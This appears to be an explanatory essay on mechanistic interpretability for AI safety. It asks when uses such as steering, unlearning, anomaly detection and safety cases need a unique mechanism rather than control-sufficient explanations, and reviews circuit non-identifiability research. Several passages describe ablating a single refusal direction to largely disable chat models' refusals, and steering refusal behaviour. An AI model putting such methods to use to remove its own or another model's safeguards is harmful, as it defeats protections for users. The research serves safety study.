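# Which safety uses of interpretability require a unique mechanism and which only need control

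## What mechanistic explanations are and what safety work asks of them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computation inside them. A mechanistic explanation describes which algorithm a network runs to produce a behaviour, and where in the network that algorithm runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's practical goals, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their behaviour, and predicting what they will do in untested situations. Several explanations of one behaviour can pass the same tests, which is a difficulty for all of these goals.

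Suppose two research teams study a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The first concludes that the model helps by default and refuses when it detects a harm it knows about. The second concludes that the model refuses by default and helps only when it recognises a request as harmless. Every test prompt is plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so both accounts predict the same response to each one. They also predict the same results when researchers copy internal states from one test prompt to another, because the signal that the first team labels "harmful" is the one that the second labels "not cleared as harmless".

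Whether it matters which explanation is true depends on the decision a developer has to make. A developer who wants the model to refuse fewer innocent questions can turn the signal down, and refusals should fall on either account. But a developer who has to forecast how the model will treat a kind of harm that first appeared after its training needs to know which account is true, because the alarm account predicts that the model will help and the gate account predicts that it will refuse.

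### Activations, features and circuits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer computes something from the lists and adds the results back to them. Some parts of a layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "agent" can reflect the preceding words "how do I make". Other parts work on each token's list separately. Training sets the network's weights, which determine what each layer computes. Activations are the numbers the layers produce for a particular input. Anyone with full access to the model can read and overwrite any activation.

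Single activations are hard to interpret because a neuron (a unit that computes one activation) often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many activations. A list of 4,000 activations marks a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and moving in a given direction in that space raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions. A feature is a direction, or some other structure in the activations, that corresponds to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), says that a feature's strength must predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the feature must change behaviour connected with the concept. For example, a "harmful request" feature should be strong when a user asks for a nerve agent, and weakening it should make the model more likely to help.

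A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either product alone. Claude's refusals tend to open with "I apologize", so the researchers traced influences backwards from the "I". Across many prompts, they found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fed into a smaller group of features for harmful requests in general, which led to refusal.

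Researchers traced circuits in a substitute network of 30 million features that only approximates Claude, so each circuit was a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, they switched off groups of features in Claude and checked whether its output changed as predicted from the circuit.

### Reading and changing a model's internals

Researchers have four basic operations for this kind of work. The simplest only reads the model's activations, using a small classifier called a probe that learns to detect a property from them. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, stores the activations *h* from one layer, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the harmful requests. If the probe then sorts new requests correctly, the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that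 later layers may never use it.

Showing that the model does use it takes an intervention. Ablation removes an activation, or one part of it. If *r* is a direction of length one and *x* an activation, then *x·r* measures how far *x* extends along *r*, and the operation

*x′ = x − (x·r) r*

deletes that part and leaves the rest alone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which deleting one direction at every layer and every token largely disabled refusal in a range of chat models.

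Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. The researcher runs the nerve agent request, saves the activations at some layer, then runs a request for a bread recipe and inserts the saved activations at the same place. If the model refuses to give the recipe, something in those activations causes refusal. Researchers usually measure the effect by the change in a score, such as the probability that the reply begins with an apology, between the normal and patched runs.

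A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations, or subtract from them, to change behaviour. A common way to get one is to average the activations over requests the model refuses, average them again over requests it answers, and take the difference. Steering then means computing

*x′ = x + α r*

while the model writes its reply, where *α* sets the strength. With the refusal direction and a large enough *α*, the model turns down the bread recipe too.

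### What the algorithm is and where it runs

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is the algorithm, a short procedure with a few variables, such as checking whether a request is harmful and refusing if it is. The "where" is the part of the network that carries out the algorithm, along with a translation from activations to variables. For example, certain neurons might mean "harmful" when their activations are in one range and "harmless" when they are in another. The translation must be consistent, meaning that running a step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running that step in the algorithm.

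*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) shows how specific an explanation can be about location. In a multilingual model, the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is weak and peaks at layer 9. The activation change that accompanies an actual refusal points in a nearly perpendicular direction and grows with depth, from a size of 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. The model therefore detects harm and writes the refusal in separate steps at separate places, so an account with a single "refusal module" would get both the algorithm and its location wrong.

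Nobody can test every algorithm against every part of a large network, so researchers start with either the parts or a candidate algorithm. Méloux and colleagues call the first strategy "where-then-what", and Sharkey and colleagues call it reverse engineering. The researcher picks a behaviour, tests components and connections one by one to see which affect it, keeps those as a circuit, and then works out what each piece computes. Lindsey and colleagues, who work this way, argue that it can reveal mechanisms nobody would have guessed, but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

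In the "what-then-where" strategy, part of what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the activations for where its variables might be represented. The search can be automated, but researchers must choose the candidate algorithms themselves, so they can't find one they never thought to test. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing candidates.

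### Two standard tests

Each strategy has its own measure of success. For a circuit it is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone disagrees with the whole model. Write *g(x)* for the model's output on input *x*, *S(x)* for the output of the circuit with the rest of the network removed, and *X* for the set of test inputs. Then

circuit error = (number of *x* in *X* with *S(x) ≠ g(x)*) ÷ (number of *x* in *X*).

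If the circuit and the model give different outputs on 6 of 200 requests, the error is 0.03. An error of zero means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on every test input. The error compares only final outputs, so it cannot show whether the researcher has interpreted the circuit's inner workings correctly. The alarm and the gate could be two interpretations of the same circuit, and the error would be the same for both.

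Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, measures how well the network's intermediate steps match those of the proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has two variables, whether the topic is dangerous and whether the user wants instructions, and refuses when both are true. The researcher picks a base input, "Who discovered nerve agents?", and a source input, "How do I bake bread?". The network answers both. The researcher then runs the algorithm on the base input but sets "wants instructions" to its value on the source input. Both variables are now true, so the algorithm refuses. Next, the researcher makes the same swap in the network, running it on the base input but overwriting the activations that supposedly hold "wants instructions" with those from the source input. If the network now refuses, the pair counts as a success, and an impressive one, since neither question draws a refusal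 by itself.

In symbols, let *Z* be a variable of the algorithm *A*, and *V* the group of activations in the network *N* that supposedly holds it. Write *A(b; Z←s)* for the algorithm's output on base *b* when *Z* takes its value from source *s*, and *N(b; V←s)* for the matching swap in the network. Then

IIA = (number of pairs *(b, s)* with *A(b; Z←s) = N(b; V←s)*) ÷ (number of pairs *(b, s)*).

A score of 1 means every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. Researchers estimate the score from a random sample of pairs for large models.

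IIA can expose a wrong explanation that ordinary testing would pass. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy example with two true-or-false inputs, where the network answers correctly on all four input combinations but does not compute the answers quite as the algorithm does. The four combinations make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm give different results on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%.

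*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure to variables spread over many neurons by rotating the coordinates of the activation space before making the swap. *PLOT* (2026) scores a rule for which activations to change and how, without translating activations into values of the variable. A high score in *PLOT* shows that interventions work as predicted, but it doesn't fully explain what the activations mean.

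### Control-sufficient explanations and unique mechanisms

An explanation is control-sufficient if it can predict how chosen interventions will affect a model's behaviour, even if other explanations also fit. "Control" here means changing behaviour by acting on a model's internals. It does not mean using oversight procedures, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, which is another sense of the word in AI safety.

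A unique mechanism is the single explanation left once the evidence has ruled out every incompatible alternative. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this ruling out of alternatives identifiability. Méloux and colleagues define incompatibility narrowly. Two explanations conflict when they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. An explanation of refusal in terms of training data therefore doesn't conflict with one in terms of circuits, and swapping the labels "0" and "1" on a variable doesn't create a new explanation.

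Refusal can be controlled without identifying a unique mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. Many of the directions differed substantially, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion. The choice of direction instead changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. The eleven directions are therefore close to interchangeable for setting the refusal rate, but not when the wording of the refusal matters. This means that an explanation is control-sufficient only relative to a stated set of interventions and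 a stated behaviour.

Barez and colleagues conclude that changing a behaviour is a much weaker achievement than identifying its mechanism, because a direction that steers refusal, for example, may be one of many internal representations of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that each influence refusal while barely affecting one another.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Méloux and colleagues, who found that many incompatible explanations can earn perfect scores on both standard tests, describe one such dispute. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that some interventions may work by activating dormant pathways, which the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate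 the model. Both points can hold at once, because intervening on a dormant pathway can control the model's behavior while revealing little about how the model works without the intervention.

### What safety work needs to decide

Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside a model is necessary to find intentions that don't show in its outputs, check that it lacks a capability, and give guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. They compare this with testing the model's outward behaviour, but don't settle whether an explanation must also be the only one that fits. That question arises for six uses, each involving a different decision.

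In steering, a developer decides whether to deploy a model with an intervention running inside it, such as one that reduces refusals of harmless medical questions. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has a given piece of knowledge or capability, and whoever verifies it must decide whether the knowledge is really gone and the model is fit for release. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output produced by a different internal process than usual, and an operator then decides whether to block it. After a model misbehaves, investigators try to establish what it believed and why it acted, and the developer uses their findings to decide whether to treat the incident as an honest error or as deception. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a company or regulator uses it to decide whether to allow that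 use. For trust, a doctor, a judge or an ordinary user decides whether to rely on what the model tells them.

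## How many explanations fit the same network

The evidence about a network often fits more than one explanation, so it matters whether a safety use needs a unique mechanism. In networks small enough for researchers to test every candidate, the number that fit ranges from a handful to hundreds of thousands. Language models are too large for a full count, but searches in them also find very different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether these circuits are rival explanations or parts of a single one.

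### Every explanation of a six-neuron network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR suits the purpose because there is more than one way to build it from simpler logic gates, for example

*a* XOR *b* = (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

*a* XOR *b* = (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*).

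The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Explaining the network means finding out which gates it uses and which neurons act as those gates.

The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, a neuron might receive two binary signals and have its highest activation for "1, 1" and its lowest for "0, 0". It is an AND gate if the cutoff between 0 and 1 is just below the highest activation, and an OR gate if the cutoff is just above the lowest. The later neurons may be consistent with either label. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543, not counting those with gates that span several neurons.

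Méloux and colleagues started with algorithms instead, and counted 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in a three-layer network. They tested only two, and found 159 ways of matching the formulas' variables to groups of neurons with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each formula. For this network, neither standard test shows which gates it uses or where they are.

### Larger networks and more tasks

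The researchers repeated both searches on networks with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. The median number of explanations rose with width, from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The circuit-first search also skipped any circuit that kept more than about 70% of the network, so its true counts are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

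Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as networks learned up to four logic gates in parallel, and did not change significantly between four and six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. A language model is very large and performs many tasks, so these two trends would have opposite effects on its number of explanations, and experiments on toy networks can't show which effect is larger.

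There is some evidence that scale alone doesn't remove the problem. The same researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s and examined only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that it is a good rule, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Even choosing a single circuit does not settle which logic gates its neurons compute. Training sparser networks doesn't seem to help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, another study of small networks on logic tasks, reports only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training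 methods that encourage sparsity, and again finds more equivalent circuits in wider layers.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their main task was a standard benchmark with sentences such as "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". The model is correct if it gives "Ana" a higher probability than "Tom", so guessing would score about 50%.

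Their method attaches an adjustable switch to every connection between the model's components, and trains the switches to minimise

*L = L*(fidelity) + *λ₁ L*(sparsity) + *λ₂ L*(completeness) + *λ₃ L*(overlap).

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers from the circuit, and the sparsity term penalises every connection it keeps. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term penalises connections that an earlier circuit already uses, which pushes each new search away from the previous results. The *λ* values set the weight of each term.

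Two searches of GPT-2 produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each circuit answered every test sentence correctly with the rest of the model switched off. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of the two. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of the same sizes from the model's roughly 32,500 connections would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap between paired circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

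Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but their own figures complicate this. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, deleting one should leave the other working. When the smaller circuit was deleted, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections and the rest of the model were left in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the model's other connections interfere with the larger circuit once the smaller one is gone.

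The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 scored over 90% by themselves. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through two components to the output, scored 86.7% by themselves. When the researchers cut any one of the three in the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above. Cutting any two lowered it to about 31%.

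Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against even a small essential core, because the model can do without any one of the connections. But their results seem more mixed. When they excluded all three connections, the search found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole benchmark. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two groups, by whether the giver was named first or second. So the three connections together look like a core for the whole benchmark, though perhaps not for each kind of sentence in it.

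Other popular search methods were also unstable. One returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences. Another returned different circuits when they changed the order in which it examined attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. That order has no effect on how the model works.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Circuits may differ because of the search that found them rather than the model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence like A B C D … A B C with D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency, added a mixed set, and ran one search method three times on each of the five sets. They repeated this in five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,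 which gave 75 circuits in total.

In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of their connections, but two circuits for the same band shared only 39%. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model has separate machinery for rare words. Makou and colleagues also added the connections that appeared for just one band to those that appeared for all five sets. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on words from that band and by 73 points on the others, so these connections were hardly specialised. In every model but the smallest, swapping activations between inputs from different bands gave an IIA of at least 0.94, practically the same as swapping within a band.

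To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model copied from the prompt or recalled an answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

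This work suggests another reading of the GPT-2 results. If a connection appears in 90% of successful circuits and the searches are independent, the probability that it appears in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most of a real core could therefore be missing from a list of connections common to every run. Something like this happened in Makou and colleagues' largest model, where the connections common to all five word sets recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those common to at least three sets recovered nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparable majority core, so it is unclear how much of the variety they found it would explain.

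Makou and colleagues think search methods draw from an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They do not claim to have identified the mechanism, and they think nobody should treat a single circuit as the answer. Their tests could also have missed specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

Different circuits sometimes do reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants, each pair from a single task. In 86 pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other but not the reverse, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant. This is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in wiring, because two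 circuits with little in common may do the same job.

### Groups of neurons

The number of explanations that fit a network also depends on which parts researchers use to describe it. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the usual view that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks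 trained to break activations into interpretable parts.

If neurons are the natural unit, there are fewer ways to divide up a network, which rules out some rival explanations, but many would remain. In their circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues required every gate to map to a single neuron and still found 45,543 interpretations.

Goodfire's essay includes a demonstration with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model answered "Scar", the villain. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons instead left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The group matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

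Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined those questions with groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A typical prompt asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model had to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz then copied activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, which tends to turn the answer into "Simba". The measure was the margin

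*m* = score("Scar") − score("Simba"),

where the scores are the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities. The answer flips when *m* drops below zero. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

| Model | Questions tested | Questions that all 12 neurons flip | Questions that two non-overlapping subsets each flip | Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* question |
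|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups did in 28 cases, but the whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and did not check what the model would write.

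Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this result is tentative. But the neurons' effects roughly add up, which would produce such a pattern. If each neuron lowered the margin by 1, overcoming a margin of 2.5 would take three neurons, and a group of 12 contains four separate sets of three. A margin of 7.5 would take eight, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. A group can therefore look unique just because the model was confident, and neurons outside the 12 might also flip the answer.

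Yavuz's first study shows how much a result can depend on how a researcher removes a neuron. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased and new questions, so the group passed the usual checks. Then Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely moved. The activations were nearly constant across questions. Zeroing had removed a steady background signal that the model needs, and there was no sign that the neurons held information about particular capitals.

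### When any algorithm fits

An IIA score depends on the mapping between activations and variables, and researchers usually restrict that mapping to linear functions, such as rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. Let *φ* be any reversible function that converts activations into new coordinates. To intervene, a researcher converts the activations from a base input *b* and a source input *s*, swaps the coordinates that supposedly hold a variable, and converts back:

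*h′ = φ⁻¹( swap[ φ(h_b), φ(h_s) ] ).*

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping *φ* gives a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, and that every layer can produce any output, given the right activations. The match is perfect because a flexible enough *φ* can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap itself, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

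This also happens in practice. Using the same names benchmark as Chen and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear mappings on Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, yet the mappings reached an IIA of 100%. Linear mappings approached a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

Restricting researchers to linear mappings would avoid the absurd results, but there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they can learn part of the task themselves.

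Testing on sentences with names that were not in the training data did expose the overfitted mappings, because their IIA fell sharply. A mapping that works only on names from its training data has memorised something about them and reveals little about the model.

### What could narrow the field

The easiest improvement is to require an explanation to reproduce more of what the model does. Chen and colleagues ran the same search method with two goals. When the circuit only had to prefer the correct name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. So some of the variety in published circuits comes from a loose criterion, but much of it remains under the stricter one.

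Researchers can also be stricter about what they leave out. Méloux and colleagues recommend a fuller version of causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for ignoring any component. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the circuit does not list. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of the core common to all their word sets by 22 to 85 percentage points. If a study zeroes neurons, Yavuz's results suggest repeating the test with activations from comparable inputs in place of zeros.

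New inputs can separate explanations that agree on the old ones. Two XOR circuits that match the network on 0s and 1s may give different outputs when an input is 10, and comparing them with the full network there could rule one out. Similarly, only an unfamiliar kind of harm distinguishes the alarm and gate accounts of refusal. But two explanations that agree across any range of tests can still differ outside it. Different explanations may also do best on different tests. One circuit might match the network closely when inputs are slightly noisy, and another when they are very large. Far from the training data, the network's own behaviour may be an accident of training, in which case matching it is little evidence of how the network normally works.

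When the evidence doesn't decide between explanations, scientists often use explanatory virtues such as simplicity, breadth and agreement with other findings. Simplicity is evidence about a network only to the extent that training produces simple computations. It is also hard to apply because an explanation can be simple in several ways. Chen and colleagues' three-connection circuit is far simpler than their circuit of 1,158 connections, but it gets about one sentence in eight wrong. A short algorithm may need a very complicated mapping to fit the network. If a model has redundant pathways, the simplest explanation will omit some of them, which could be a serious problem for anyone trying to disable a dangerous capability.

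Breadth of testing seems a better guide, because an explanation that holds for rephrased questions, new names and several kinds of intervention has had more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal by Vilas and colleagues (2024), modelled on cognitive neuroscience, to test explanations at several levels and against several criteria instead of optimising a single score.

### Rival accounts and different levels of detail

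Several explanations of a network can all be true if they describe the same process in more or less detail. For example, "the network computes XOR", "it combines an OR gate with an AND gate" and a full list of the neurons involved are compatible. But two explanations conflict if one labels a neuron as an AND gate and the other labels it as an OR gate, because they differ on what the neuron represents when exactly one input is 1. At most one can be right about this intermediate step, even though both predict the final answer.

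Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches might return different circuits. The search may be unstable, so that arbitrary details decide which connections it keeps. Several small circuits may each be sufficient in isolation, although the model normally runs one larger process that includes them all. Or the model may really have redundant pathways, in which case two explanations that name different circuits can both be true, unless each is meant to be complete. Most existing experiments fit more than one of these possibilities. Makou and colleagues argue that researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to show that a model has redundant pathways.

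Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure whether two models share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. Then they check whether two variants of one model have more similar activations than variants of different models do. Each of *n* rounds makes this comparison once from each model's side. If *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variants of the same model are closer,

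congruity = 1 − |*s/n* − 1|.

If the models work the same way, their variants should be indistinguishable, so variants of the same model are closer in about half of the 2*n* comparisons and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, built a transformer for each, and made 100 variants of every transformer. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and the other two counted numbers to detect duplicates. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore distinguished variations on a method from different methods. The description "it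 sorts the list" fits only the sorting models, but it is too coarse to identify which of the four sorting algorithms a model uses.

On the names benchmark, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. They also had to rely on published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter when making variants of these models, so a mistake in one of those circuits would carry over into the measure.

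## How to tell what a use requires of an explanation

Rival explanations of a network matter to a developer only if they lead to different decisions. The alarm and gate accounts of refusal do so when the developer has to forecast how a model will treat a new kind of harm, but not when the aim is just fewer refusals. A short test extends this reasoning to any use of an explanation:

1. State the decision, including the options.
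2. List the explanations that the evidence leaves open.
3. For each explanation, work out which option would be best if it were true.
4. If the answer is always the same, the use does not need a unique mechanism. If it varies, look for evidence that would separate the explanations that favour one option from those that favour another.

Let *E* be the set of explanations that fit the evidence, and *d(e)* the best option if explanation *e* is true. The developer needs more evidence only if *E* contains two explanations with

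*d(e₁) ≠ d(e₂)*,

and the new evidence has to separate only such pairs. Suppose ten explanations remain, of which seven favour releasing a model and three favour holding it back. An experiment that rules out the three settles the matter, even if nobody ever learns which of the seven is true. Likewise, the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network would be harmless to anyone whose decision came out the same under all of them.

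The decision test adapts an idea from causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term estimand for the quantity that would answer a researcher's question. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation in a class but differs between classes. Measuring it then reveals the right class, but not the right explanation within it. The decision test, which is not part of the paper's framework, replaces the estimand with the best option.

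Researchers can rarely rule out an explanation completely, so step 3 also requires weighing how likely each explanation is and how much harm a mistake would do. A 2% chance that a model has a second route to an unwanted output is tolerable if the output is an unnecessary apology, but not if it is working instructions for a nerve agent. Sometimes the developer can avoid this judgment by choosing an option that is right under every explanation, such as blocking both suspected routes.

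Step 2 is harder, because researchers can list only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Barez and colleagues describe how three teams explained networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic that includes combining rotations. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representation theory, a branch of algebra. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different algorithm, based on dividing a group into equal blocks. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. A list made in 2023 would have lacked the two later explanations, so a finding that every listed explanation favours the same option is always provisional.

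### What different experiments can show

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort questions about a network, with refusal as their running example. The ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one.

The lowest rung is association. Suppose *h* is the activations at some layer and *y* is whether the model refuses. If *p(y | h)* differs from *p(y)*, the activations carry information about refusal, which is the most a probe can show.

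The middle rung is intervention. Researchers set the activations to a chosen value *h̃* and compare

*p(y | do(h := h̃))* with *p(y)*,

where "do" means that somebody imposed the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that the change affects refusal on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that these activations are the only cause of refusal, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

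The top rung is counterfactual and concerns a single event. For example, if a user has already jailbroken the model with a particular prompt, the question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. An average effect isn't enough to establish this, because an intervention can raise the refusal rate from 40% to 90% and still fail on that prompt.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest ones. A researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day. The harder part is choosing what to hold fixed. If later components compensate when a researcher deletes an earlier one, the result depends on whether the researcher allows that compensation.

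Evidence from a higher rung of the ladder doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. For example, removing everything outside a circuit is an intervention, and very different circuits in GPT-2 passed that test. An explanation can therefore fall short because its evidence comes from too low a rung, or because evidence from the right rung still fits several answers.

Published papers often use stronger language than their experiments support, at least on a literal reading. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compare the rung implied by each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. For example, if researchers trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept, the gap was two rungs. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap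 of two, so the wording was too strong in 53.5%. The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, which often used the phrase "the circuit" when the experiments had only shown that the circuit was sufficient.

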